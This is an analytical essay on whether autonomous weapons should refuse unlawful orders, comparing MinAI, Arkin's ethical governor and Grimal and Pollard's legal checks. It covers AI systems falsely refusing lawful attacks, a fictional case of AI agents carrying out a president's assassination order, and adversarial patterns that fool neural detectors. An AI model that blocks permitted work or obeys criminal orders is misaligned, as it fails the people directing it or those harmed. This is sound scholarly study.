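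Ordinary safety interlocks suggest that this goes too far. Some courts order drink-drivers to fit a device that keeps the car from starting when it detects alcohol on their breath. A driver who stays sober because he does not want to hurt anyone still obeys the law deliberately, although the car would not have started if he had been drunk. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used similar examples in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if something would have prevented them from doing otherwise. In the same way, a commander who orders only lawful attacks keeps all of his agency when his weapon has a working refusal rule.

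The law also covers a commander whose unlawful order is refused by a machine. Additional Protocol I forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, so giving that order is a breach even if every weapon refuses it. Under the Rome Statute, a person can be guilty of an attempted crime if he takes a substantial step towards it and circumstances independent of his intentions prevent it. Pressing the release for a weapon that then refuses would probably qualify. If a machine's refusal destroys a commander's agency, so does a private's, yet the law requires privates to refuse manifestly unlawful orders.

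Holland Michel's argument is stronger if the comparison with interlocks fails. A breath test measures alcohol, whereas a machine that applies the law of attack makes judgements that Article 57 assigns to people. A planner who knows that the software blocks disproportionate strikes might send it every possible target and treat whatever it accepts as lawful. He would then have verified nothing, and the danger would come from the attacks the machine allowed. He could rely much less on a narrow rule, since it leaves him all the difficult cases. The argument from agency, like the one about reliability, is therefore mainly a problem for the broad rule.

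Holland Michel also grants that the practical results of a machine's refusal may be indistinguishable from those of deliberate compliance with the law. That would settle the matter for many people. Schieman admits some sympathy with the objection that commanders just want machines that act in accordance with the law, whether or not they explicitly follow its rules. The people in the crowd would presumably agree, since their survival matters more than whether the commander can take credit for it.

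### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky also write about human agency, but they oppose the autonomous weapon itself, even assuming it follows the law better than people do, because the law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. They borrow an example that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not feel like shooting someone so visibly a fellow creature.

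A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would have shot him. In a shorter account for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, Shany and Shereshevsky warn that such a weapon would in practice turn the law's permission to attack into an instruction to attack. Armies that used these weapons widely could move from using some of the force the law allows to using all of it, all the time.

Shany and Shereshevsky value a soldier's choice itself, even when the soldier spares someone on a whim. Because soldiers can choose, their actions remain their own, and the people they aim at can hope to be spared. Shany and Shereshevsky do not base their case on compassion, since soldiers also bring anger and cruelty to war.

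Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary human soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that critics do not have to idealise anyone, because the law was made for people with human limitations and so suits them. Heller's complaint mostly doesn't apply to Shany and Shereshevsky, whose argument requires only that a soldier be able to hold his fire. But it surely matters how often soldiers do so, and we can't learn that from stories like Orwell's. If a weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, a small chance of mercy for enemy combatants would be a poor reason to reject it.

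They concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that a weapon designed to show more restraint than the law requires would weaken it, although they see few signs that states plan to build one. A state could also get some of the same restraint by setting rules of engagement stricter than the law. Those rules would spare some lawful targets, but through policy rather than anyone's choice at the moment of attack.

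Shany and Shereshevsky's argument gives less support to leaving refusal to people than it might seem to. A rule requiring refusal of unlawful orders would not have saved Orwell's soldier, because shooting him was lawful, so such a rule does not answer their objection to autonomous weapons. (Replacing soldiers with these weapons also removes people who could refuse criminal orders, a loss that the next section discusses.) But if a person operates a drone and its designers add a rule against firing on the shipwrecked, the operator can still decline any shot. He loses only the ability to carry out a crime, a freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky do not defend. Their argument is a reason to keep a person in control of firing, which is compatible with a machine that sometimes blocks a shot.

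### Warning the person who decides

People who oppose machine refusal can still support a system that warns the operator, shows him the evidence and asks him to confirm. In the case of the truck, the screen might mark the three children in the latest image, show the intelligence report about the mortar with the report's age, and give estimates of the blast radius and how long the drone can wait. The operator would then fire, wait or cancel, and the system would record what he had seen.

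This keeps the weapon reliable, since it delays a lawful attack by at most a few seconds. The operator would also find it harder to plead ignorance, because a record that he saw the children and pressed "confirm" would be useful evidence of what he knew. Shany and Shereshevsky think their objection to autonomous weapons largely doesn't apply to decision aids, because a person can still reject the machine's advice.

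However, they mean a formal ability to reject it, which people may rarely use. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, even over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Shany and Shereshevsky give the example of software that locates a weapons cache in a residential building and reports with certainty that no civilians are there. A commander in heavy fighting may not question the report.

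They add that nobody has studied thoroughly how far soldiers defer to such tools, and the experiments they summarise had mixed results. Horowitz and Kahn gave members of the public a surveillance identification task. Participants trusted people more than AI when both were highly trained, but trusted AI more when both were poorly trained. Familiarity with AI made them more likely to rely on it. Whyte found that decision-makers in cyber conflicts relied on AI more readily when it assisted human intelligence work than when it was their only source. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that national security experts were less likely to start military action when an AI had done the intelligence analysis than when human analysts had.

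Some of these people clearly distrusted the machine. But such experiments cannot reproduce combat, where people are tired and frightened and have seconds to decide. A more worrying case comes from the Iraq war, where an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British board of inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

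The Patriot's software wrongly indicated a threat, whereas a legal warning would prompt the operator to hesitate. Automation bias could lead some operators to cancel lawful attacks because of a warning, which would amount to false refusals made by people. Others might treat the absence of a warning as clearance. If most warnings turned out to be false alarms, operators would also learn to click through them, including valid ones such as the warning about the children.

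Training can help only up to a point. Devitt argues that soldiers can practise quick, instinctive responses, including ethical ones, but cannot speed up deliberate reasoning in the same way. In slow operations, the attention of someone who watches an uneventful screen for hours will drift. An operator who receives a warning after six such hours and has ten seconds to answer it faces both problems.

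The person's decision also depends on what the software has already done with the evidence. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that using agents built on language models for intelligence analysis and battle management poses a risk to human judgement that may be impossible to remove. If an agent has chosen which reports to combine and how to interpret them, the operator confirms a summary and may never see the report that contradicts it. Bode's policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes agency as shared between people and machines when they interact. Bode (2026) told a UN meeting in June that discussions of human control give this too little recognition. If she is right, saying that a person decides leaves open how much of the decision is theirs.

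Warnings fail when nobody can receive them. Designers must choose whether a drone that has lost its radio link attacks or waits when no answer comes. If it attacks, the warning was useless, and if it waits, it has refused the order, at least until the link returns. Anyone who wants an autonomous weapon to ask for confirmation has therefore accepted some machine refusal.

### Limits set in advance

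The commander could make that choice himself before the drone takes off. Devitt proposes *advance control directives*, modelled on the documents in which patients record which treatments they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would draw up the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations that slow down fast operations or speed up slow ones. It would describe the system and where it can operate, list the missions it may carry out, record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and state who is responsible for what. Devitt writes that this planning would be "as much about what systems will not do, as about what they will do".

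This gives supporters of machine refusal an answer to both objections. If the commander orders the drone not to fire when it sees children within fifty metres of the target, a drone that holds its fire is carrying out his order. He can plan for it because he chose the distance. He also keeps his agency, since he decided to spare the children and used a machine to do it. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2025) defends a related idea, that people can use such systems to extend their own will and so remain in control and responsible.

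The answer works well for limits as definite as fifty metres, but less well for a directive that tells the drone to refuse "disproportionate" attacks. The commander chose the word, but the software determines which attacks it covers, and the result may surprise him as much as if someone else had written the rule. The refusal is his own in any useful sense only if he could have foreseen roughly when it would happen.

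Devitt acknowledges that such things are hard to foresee. There is a wealth of evidence that medical directives do not lead to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover every combination of illness and treatment. Battlefields are no easier to predict. Devitt replies that machines can be limited to functions for which planning is possible, but notes that a machine cannot later change its mind about the agreement. A commander who received only part of the relevant information has not really consented to the directive, just as a misled patient has not consented to treatment. Even a sound limit is still vulnerable to the cardboard wheels.

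Another difficulty arises when the commander changes his mind. A later order normally replaces an earlier one from the same person. If he tells the drone on Monday to avoid the market and on Tuesday to attack it, a drone that refuses is no longer doing what he wants. He could specify on Monday that the drone should ignore any later order to attack. That might suit a commander who fears his own temper in battle, but the safeguard works only if the commander chooses to set it up, and one who plans a crime will not do so.

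The reply therefore fails in the cases that the law on unlawful orders was made for. At Kafr Qasim, the border police had the order to shoot anyone found outside before the first villagers came home. A machine given that order as its directive would have had no grounds to refuse. Patzig would probably not have programmed his submarine's guns to spare the lifeboats. To stop such a commander, somebody above him would have to set a limit that he could not remove. The machine would then be refusing on the orders of his superiors or his state, and the commander would no longer have been stopped only by himself.

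## The case for refusing only manifestly unlawful orders

A commander who wants to massacre a village or seize a parliament needs people to drive the trucks, guard the doors and fire the guns, and some of them may refuse. If machines take over these jobs, fewer people can refuse. A state may therefore want the machines to refuse such orders.

### Fewer people who can say no

Rasha Abdul Rahim, an adviser at Amnesty International, wrote in 2015 that "killer robots" would be incapable of refusing orders. As an example of what would be lost, she cited the Egyptian army's refusal to fire on mass protests in January 2011. Egypt's military chief later said that nobody had asked the army to shoot, which makes the example less clear. Soldiers do sometimes refuse, but protesters cannot count on it. In August 2013 Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of protesters in one day.

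A crime that needs many people can fail even if each of them is unlikely to refuse. If a plot needs fifty people and each is independently 95 per cent likely to obey, the chance that all fifty obey is about 8 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, since people copy each other, and one refusal may not stop a crime. The killing at My Lai continued although Dursi and Maples refused to take part. But fifty drones with the same software are more like a single subordinate, because if one obeys an order, the others probably will too. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* argues that an army that wants to do twice as much harm with guns must recruit twice as many soldiers, whereas with autonomous weapons it only needs more weapons.

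Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied this argument to democracies in a New York Times interview in February 2026. Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026) reports that he said constitutional protections in the military depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". Fully autonomous weapons might remove that protection. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes an essay in which he worried about too few "fingers on the button", meaning a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also accepted that such weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracies. Anthropic's limits on autonomous drone swarms became part of a dispute with the Pentagon.

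*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional case set in 2032. An American president who is losing her re-election campaign secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. She sends the order through an AI adviser that can transmit commands directly down the chain of command. The agents hack the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, killing everyone on board.

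A human officer who received that order would have a duty to disobey it and would risk prison by obeying. His fear of prison matters even more if the president cannot be prosecuted for a military order, as one disputed reading of the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Trump v. United States* holds. An AI agent has no prison sentence to fear. If it is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", which avoids crimes only to keep its superior out of trouble, the president's immunity would remove that reason too.

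They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and to require designers to build agents that refuse to take illegal actions. Software currently has no legal duties to breach. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before giving an agent power, governments should verify that it obeys the law, even when somebody instructs it not to.

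These proposals differ greatly in scope. Amnesty International wants a ban, and it is as worried about the police as about armies. Its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) covers weapons meant to injure or subdue as well as lethal ones. It points out that the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva does not apply to riots and other internal disturbances, where a government would be most likely to turn weapons on its own citizens. Amodei mainly objects to large autonomous forces controlled by very few people. O'Keefe and colleagues would let governments use AI agents for many tasks, provided the agents follow central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They do not insist on perfect obedience to every law, and they think an agent might sometimes be allowed to take a legal risk.

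None of them proposes the narrow rule, but their argument supports it better than it supports anything stricter, at least in war. Automation removes the safeguard of a soldier who has a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders and who usually obeys doubtful ones. A machine that followed the narrow rule would restore that safeguard. The broad rule would add one that armies never had, so it needs its own justification.

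Coups are harder to fit into this reasoning. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, troops went to the National Assembly, and officers later testified that their superiors had told them to drag lawmakers out. Some of them held back. Such an order need not break the law of war, so a machine would have to apply some constitutional law to refuse it. A drone that only checks whether its target has surrendered would not flag the order.

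### Minimally-just AI

The most developed design for a narrow rule has more modest aims. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose that states build "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, into their weapons. They suggest that a missile that can already home in on a target could also identify a red cross and abort the strike.

In this design, people choose the target and send it to the weapon. The weapon's sensors search the target area for protected objects and for behaviour such as surrender as it approaches. If the weapon detects something protected that the targeting staff did not expect, it disobeys the order and follows a failsafe instruction. The system records what happened so that people can review it. A drone can hold its fire, but a missile in flight has to come down somewhere, so its failsafe must include a safer place to hit or a way to destroy itself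 harmlessly.

The things the weapon would have to recognise range from fairly easy to very hard. Protected symbols such as the red cross and red crescent are designed to be conspicuous. For hospitals, schools and religious sites, the weapon can carry a list of coordinates, which requires no image recognition, though somebody must keep the list current. Surrender is harder to recognise because people do it in many ways, although Galliott and Scholz would also accept a signal from an electronic beacon. The wounded are harder still, since a man lying on the ground may be unconscious or aiming a rifle. Scholz and Galliott's conference version of the proposal, in *AI in Weapons*, includes people hors de combat only "potentially" and describes the recognition problems as ranging from easy to more difficult, but not impossible.

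MinAI can block an attack that a person has ordered, but it cannot choose a target or authorise an attack. Its errors therefore cannot make the weapon attack someone whom no person had chosen to attack. If the software misses a red cross, the missile strikes as it would have without MinAI. If it sees a red cross where there is none, it blocks the attack and an enemy position survives.

The case for this rule depends on people behaving as they did before it was introduced. As with any refusal rule, planners may check targets less carefully, and a commander whose missile aborts may use artillery instead. Training and supervision can reduce these risks, but not the risk that a weapon picks the wrong target by itself.

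### Why try the smaller task first

Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with "maximally-just" AI, or MaxAI, which would reason about everything ethically permissible in an attack. They consider the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" the most advanced attempt at MaxAI. MaxAI would have to interpret rules of engagement and weigh proportionality. Unlike MinAI, it could also recognise that a lethal action was morally required when its engineers had not foreseen the need.

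Galliott and Scholz expect the smaller task, MinAI, to succeed sooner for several reasons. MinAI has few constraints, and engineers can fix many of them in advance, so the software has less to interpret. It works within the ordinary targeting process, where people still make the difficult decisions. MaxAI would probably rely on complex neural networks, which perform well in controlled settings but are hard to question or supervise in open ones such as roads and war zones. A weapon that may lose contact with its base must also carry its own computer, and armies may not want to put an expensive one in something they expect to destroy. Galliott and Scholz also fear that officers who leave hard moral decisions to a machine will lose the skill to make them, so an army could not easily return those decisions to people.

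Some of this is out of date. In 2018 it was reasonable to assume that a computer could follow only legal rules that had been translated into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models undermine this assumption because they can read and reason about laws as written. The paper therefore rejects hard-coding a few commands. But this progress helps more with law than with facts. Even a model that can explain proportionality well cannot infer from the law how many people are asleep in a building. The largest models also run in data centres, so a drone without a radio link cannot use them.

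The case for a narrow rule holds even if machines are good at legal reasoning. If the software can recognise surrendered soldiers and marked ambulances accurately, it should rarely refuse a lawful order. A commander can also read the list of orders the drone will refuse before an operation and tell his engineers what will make it stop, which addresses much of the complaint that such weapons are unpredictable.

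Testing is also easier. Engineers can photograph a red cross from different heights, in rain, or half covered in dust, and nobody will dispute the right answer for any picture. Galliott and Scholz suggest making the ability to recognise protected objects a recommended standard in the legal reviews that Article 36 requires, and sharing the code and data so that poorer states could afford it. Proportionality is harder to test because two experienced military lawyers can disagree about the same strike, and the engineers would have to decide which of them the software should imitate.

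Under the narrow rule, the machine also does not have to judge military advantage. The value of destroying a bridge may depend on an offensive planned for next week, and a commander has good reason not to store that plan on a drone. Killing prisoners is unlawful whatever the commander hopes to gain, so the machine can refuse that order without any information about his plans.

MinAI also covers some harder cases. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it, usually after the enemy has ignored a warning. An ambulance parked beside an artillery battery does not make the battery immune, although the attacker must consider the people in the ambulance. A weapon that aborts whenever it detects an unexpected red cross in the blast area will therefore refuse some lawful attacks. A state might accept this as policy, but it should not describe every such refusal as preventing a crime.

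### Borrowed red crosses

An obvious way to defeat MinAI is to put a false red cross on an ammunition lorry. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is perfidy, which Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids. Strictly, that article covers killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by betraying his trust in legal protection. Using the emblem only to shelter a lorry breaks Article 38, on the misuse of recognised emblems. It is illegal either way, but Galliott and Scholz admit that many fighters do not obey the law.

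Their practical reply is better. A red cross is easy to see from the air, so the attacker can spot a new one through surveillance and ask the Red Cross whether it is genuine. If it is false, the targeting staff can record it as expected. MinAI responds only to *unexpected* protected objects, so the weapon will then attack. The trick might work once or twice before planners discover it, but it would also reveal where the enemy's lorries are.

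The same feature would also let through the crimes that the law on manifestly unlawful orders was made for. A commander who intends to bomb a hospital expects to find one there, and if he can enter it as a known object, the hospital would not trigger the weapon to stop. MinAI in this form protects against an honest mistake much better than against a criminal order. To protect against both, it would need to let the staff clear a false red cross but prevent a commander from clearing a real one, for instance by requiring approval from someone outside his command.

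More sophisticated deception can use changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice but make a neural network misidentify it. An enemy might paint a pattern that the missile classifies as a red cross but people do not see. Somebody who wanted a massacre could instead disguise a real emblem with what looks like ordinary weathering. In an experiment that Galliott and Scholz describe, researchers put wear-like marks on stop signs, cropped the images by hand, and made a network classify every sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Another team repeated the test with a detector, which first has to find the sign in a wider scene, and it identified every sign correctly.

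Galliott and Scholz find it hard to imagine a pattern that would defeat a detector from every angle and distance and in all light, though they call for more research. They were too optimistic, since other researchers fooled some detectors with specially printed stop signs in 2018. Their proposal to publish the code would help friendly engineers find such weaknesses, but enemies could use it to practise fooling the detectors.

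A false refusal caused by a fake emblem is also less harmful than it may seem if it happens rarely, because the attacker can usually attack later. The harm is more serious if fake emblems become common, because soldiers who have repeatedly seen red crosses on ammunition lorries will trust them less on ambulances. The law against misusing the emblem exists partly to prevent this loss of trust, but a weapon that never fires on anything marked with a red cross makes misuse more rewarding.

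### Surrendering to an aircraft

Article 41 protects a person only if he clearly expresses his intention to surrender, but from several kilometres up, raised hands may be a few pixels. Still, when Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths in 1991 at an American drone that was finding targets for a battleship's guns, the people watching its video understood that they were surrendering. Human judgement has also failed. According to military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, an American helicopter crew in Iraq reported in 2007 that two men were trying to surrender, and killed them after a military lawyer said that nobody could surrender to an aircraft.

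Robert Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) examines the ethics of using autonomous weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender. He links this to whether such a system is more like a weapon or the platform that carries it. Nobody expects an artillery shell in flight to detect a white flag, but a gunship's crew should notice one. A missile a few seconds from impact is close to the shell. A drone that circles a trench for an hour before selecting when to strike performs the crew's role, so its designers can hardly excuse a failure to recognise surrender by comparing the drone to a shell.

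Galliott and Scholz can reply that MinAI is worthwhile even if it doesn't recognise every surrender. Recognising one in three would still be better than an ordinary bomb, which can't recognise any. They would also use beacons, which soldiers could switch on to signal surrender in a form machines can easily read. But an army would have to issue these beacons to its own troops, and many commanders would rather punish a soldier for carrying one. Beacons would suit isolated groups or ships' crews better than conscripts in a trench.

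*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* replies more generally to people who say that machines cannot reliably tell a fighter from someone hors de combat. It argues that these critics wrongly treat reliability as a simple measure that is straightforward to derive. A system's success rate at noon over open desert is a poor guide to its success rate in a wood at dusk. This is fair, but it also applies to defenders of the narrow rule. If they claim that the rule is easy to test and include surrender in it, they need to say in which conditions they tested it.

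The argument that MinAI can only help holds when it is added to an attack that people would have made anyway, such as a bombing whose target a person chose. It does not justify replacing people with weapons that choose their own targets. Those weapons should be compared with a human gunner rather than a bomb, because a drone that finds its own targets and misses two surrenders in three may kill people whom the gunner would have spared.

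### The harm that gets through

Much civilian harm in war comes from orders that are not manifestly unlawful. Analysts misread a video, an informant lies, or a commander thinks that killing a militant is worth the risk to the militant's neighbours. Abdul Rahim cites leaked American documents according to which 90 per cent of the people killed by drone strikes in one five-month period were not the intended targets. She adds the caution "if confirmed", and those people were not necessarily civilians. But even if the figure were much lower, a rule against firing on the wounded or the shipwrecked would have stopped few of those strikes.

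MinAI would catch some mistakes. Galliott and Scholz mention a missile that hits a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrives. MinAI is designed to prevent the first kind of strike. The second is harder because the train carries no protective emblem and the bridge may be a lawful target, so the strike's legality depends on whether the passengers' deaths would be excessive. The weapon must either assess that or follow a flat rule never to hit a passenger train. The flat rule is simple and probably sensible, because the attacker can normally wait for the train to pass, but designers would have to expand their narrow design with many more such rules to cover buses, markets and apartment blocks.

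Defenders of the narrow rule can accept that most harm comes from attacks it does not cover. Planners and commanders keep all their duties under Article 57, and the machine adds a last check against manifestly unlawful attacks. If the check saves some people and rarely obstructs a lawful attack, it is worth having even though it fails to save others. This is a good reply to anyone who would prefer no refusal rule, but it does not answer those who think a machine could do more. It also assumes that officers will not treat every attack the software allows as lawful.

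MinAI also leaves out some of the clearest crimes. The villagers in the ditch at My Lai wore no red cross, and the workers returning to Kafr Qasim were not surrendering, because they did not know that anyone was about to shoot them. A crowd in Cairo would not have carried any sign on the list either. To stop such killings, a weapon would have to recognise unarmed people taking no part in fighting, which brings back much of the difficulty of distinction. Alternatively, a system could examine the order itself. A language model could recognise an instruction to kill everyone in a village from its wording alone, but a drone that receives only the village's coordinates has no wording to examine.

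## The case for testing every attack

A commander wants to bomb a house to kill a low-ranking militant and expects twelve neighbours to die with him. The militant is a lawful target and the neighbours carry no protective emblem, so a machine that follows the narrow rule would probably assist. Under the broad rule, the machine has to work out whether twelve deaths are too many.

Two designs show how a military AI system might test every attack. Engineers led by the roboticist Ronald Arkin built a prototype in 2009 and ran it in simulations. The lawyers Grimal and Pollard proposed a longer series of legal checks and tried them on imaginary cases.

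### The ethical governor

Arkin's *ethical governor* is software meant to keep armed robots within the law, much as James Watt's governor kept steam engines from running too fast. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the parts that carry them out. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor either allows the shot or substitutes a harmless action, such as flying on.

The governor first needs evidence. The sensors assign each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a measure of certainty. The governor counts a target as identified only if the certainty meets a threshold that mission planners set beforehand. It combines this identification with maps and orders to produce statements that are either true or false, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital.

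The governor then applies two kinds of rule to these statements. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. One of them forbids an attack on a target close to a cultural landmark. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for the mission, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys. If F₁ to Fₙ stand for the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ for the obligations, the robot may fire only if

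not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ), and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₘ).

The robot may attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. It therefore needs both a lawful target and an order to attack targets of that kind. If it has both and the expected damage is acceptable, it attacks, so it would not spare a man like the half-dressed soldier Orwell chose not to shoot.

To limit the damage, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and works through the points from which the aircraft could release it. It discards any point where the blast would break a prohibition, estimates the damage from each of the others and keeps the one with the least. It then looks up whether a target of this importance justifies that much damage. If so, the robot attacks. Otherwise the governor repeats the search with the next most effective weapon, and it blocks the attack if none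 of the weapons passes.

| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage the prototype accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 and 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The engineers made up these values and the weapon statistics for the demonstration. They gave a 500-pound guided bomb a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, a Hellfire missile 20 per cent and a chain gun 2 per cent.

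In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. The governor treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocks the attack and reports why. The prototype lists this prohibition as part of the law of war. But the law does not protect every cemetery as a cultural landmark, and soldiers at a funeral remain lawful targets, so this was probably a false refusal. A commander might still want the restriction as policy. In 2006, American forces in Afghanistan held their fire on a similar gathering of Taliban and cited their rules of engagement.

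In the other simulation, the drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a full apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor chooses the bomb and a release point that spares both buildings but may kill whoever is in the taxi. It searches over weapons and release positions but doesn't consider releasing the weapon later. A pilot might have waited for the taxi or the convoy to move, and Article 57 would require him to wait if that was feasible and had no drawback.

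Both simulations assumed that the drone had identified the enemy correctly. The engineers called this a major assumption and expected future sensors to justify it. If the sensors labelled a wedding party as a convoy, the governor would correctly apply its rules to false information.

The US Army Research Office supported the work. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that the system would also send messages to military lawyers for review after an action, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. He had handed in the governor and received little feedback, and he could not say whether the Department of Defense intended to use it.

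### Robot rules of engagement

Arkin's governor restrains a robot that selects its own targets. Grimal and Pollard consider a system that can refuse an order to use force but cannot decide to use force on its own. It could be a missile that re-examines its target before impact, or software that reviews orders at a headquarters. They call their test the *robot rules of engagement* and divide it into four steps so that each part of the system has one simple task.

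The system first authenticates the order by confirming that it comes from somebody entitled to give it. This matters most when orders arrive as code or over a long-distance link.

In the second step, three separate programs check distinction, proportionality and precautions. If any of them finds a breach, the system refuses. The checks keep running while the system carries out the order, so they can also catch an attack that became unlawful after the commander ordered it.

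In the third step, the system compares the order with treaties, customary law, military manuals and the rules of engagement. It also looks for signs that the person giving the order was acting out of revenge or fear. In the last step, the system either lets the order proceed, repeating the checks if there is time, or refuses it. It can refuse in one of three ways, which differ in how much freedom they leave the commander to try again.

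The chart that sets out these steps misstates the proportionality test. It has the system refuse if the value of the target is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Under the law, the system should refuse if the *civilian harm* is excessive in relation to that advantage. Grimal and Pollard describe the rule correctly elsewhere, so this is presumably a slip, but a programmer who followed the chart would build a machine that blocks proportionate attacks.

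The third step raises a more serious problem because it goes beyond the law of attack. Grimal and Pollard would have the machine reject an order that complies with the law if human error has shaped it, and they count revenge as such an error. Yet an officer who hates the enemy may still lawfully shell an artillery battery. By the definition used here, every refusal of a lawful order on these grounds is a false refusal.

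They also do not explain how software would recognise revenge. An order to attack a village an hour after a patrol died nearby might be a reprisal, or the army might have just learned where the bomb-makers live. A system could reasonably ask for a second opinion on such an order, but it would need much better evidence to block it.

Their argument about military manuals is more convincing. They imagine a robot ordered to get information from prisoners "by any means necessary". If its instructions allowed torture, as American legal memoranda effectively did under President George W. Bush, the robot should still refuse. Manuals may explain a treaty or add restrictions to it, but they cannot reduce what the treaty requires.

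### The fighter pilot and the submarine

Grimal and Pollard apply their test to a pilot in a dogfight who has locked on to an enemy aircraft and decides to fire. He authenticated himself when he logged in at the start of his shift. The system confirms the target and then assesses proportionality itself, nearly always reaching the same conclusion as the pilot. But it might have data showing that falling debris could hit people on the ground whom he cannot see through cloud, in which case it would warn him or refuse.

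They include friendly troops among the people at risk. Danger to those troops is a good reason to hold fire, but the reason is tactical rather than legal, since the proportionality rule protects civilians. They also accept that a dogfight may move too fast for the system to carry out the third step. With more time, the system might discover that the aircraft had entered a no-fly zone.

They concede that the checks may slightly increase the danger to the pilot, and compare them to the systems that push an aircraft's nose down when it is about to stall. They think similar checks might have saved Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988. But they acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system grounded Boeing's 737 MAX. Bad sensor data had led the software to force the nose down repeatedly, and two crashes killed 346 people. The comparison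 therefore supports refusal only if the machine is right more often than the pilot when the two disagree.

In the nuclear case, a president orders an attack during a war between two nuclear powers. A submarine commander and a general in charge of other launch sites receive the order. All communications then fail, so nobody can ask the president what he meant or whether he has changed his mind.

The launch code authenticates the order. The order can also pass the distinction check, because a nuclear weapon could be aimed at a military base. Grimal and Pollard suggest that the system might have to treat the proportionality check as passed if the strategic command has authorised the launch together with all the expected civilian deaths. The system would then rely on the command's judgement of proportionality instead of testing it.

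The precautions check does more, because the system should stop the launch, at least until it has more information, if it calculates that another weapon would achieve a similar result. Grimal and Pollard think a machine that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would obey this order, since the target is military, a higher authority has accepted the deaths and the order looks reasonable. Yet their broad rule is weakest for nuclear weapons, where a mistaken order would do the most damage. There they recommend only the mildest form of refusal, which amounts to cautioning the commander, because people will keep control of strategic decisions.

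### Why a machine could meet a higher standard

Grimal and Pollard reject the soldier's test because it makes too little use of what a machine can do. Soldiers hesitate to refuse orders because they fear a court-martial, the contempt of their comrades or the loss of their career, and because they may have spent years learning to obey. A machine has none of these reasons to hesitate. It can also search a large body of law and instructions faster than the submarine commander, who is not a lawyer and has trained to follow launch orders strictly. Grimal and Pollard conclude that the machine should "operate as though it was a military lawyer".

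The case for testing every attack is strong. The lenient test for soldiers governs punishment and does not make an attack lawful. A disproportionate strike breaks the law even if nobody in the gun crew could have recognised the breach. Requiring a machine to test every attack therefore adds no new restriction on attacks, provided the machine applies the rule correctly.

Suppose a system has accurately worked out that a strike would unlawfully kill forty people. Under the narrow rule, the system should still assist if an ordinary soldier with less information would not have noticed that the strike was unlawful. A defender of the rule has to justify that result, since a soldier who actually knew the strike was unlawful would not have that excuse.

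Grimal and Pollard add an argument from the duty to take precautions. A commander may break the law if he could feasibly use a weapon that can check for civilians but chooses a cruder one that kills more of them. He need not use the better weapon every time, since he may have only a few. But a duty to use the technology would mean little if he could ignore its findings. A drone can also wait for a clearer picture without putting a crew at risk, whereas a pilot who waits may die.

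Arkin makes the bolder claim that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do now. Routledge, which published his book on the subject, advertises that the first steps towards such robots are within reach. Simulations with invented weapon statistics cannot establish that. Even a machine programmed with all the law would need the facts of an attack to apply it.

### Estimating the casualties

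Armed forces already calculate one side of the proportionality test. *Collateral damage estimation* forecasts how much harm a planned strike will do to civilians and civilian objects. A 2012 instruction from the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the work into five levels. Analysts begin by confirming the target and looking for civilian or protected buildings within reach of the weapon's effects. If they find any, they examine the strike more closely, considering the size of the target, the type of weapon, its fuse and the construction of nearby buildings. They stop when they find a method with a low risk of collateral damage. If no method meets that standard, they estimate casualties.

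That estimate is roughly a multiplication:

expected casualties = affected area × people per unit of area × share of them killed or injured.

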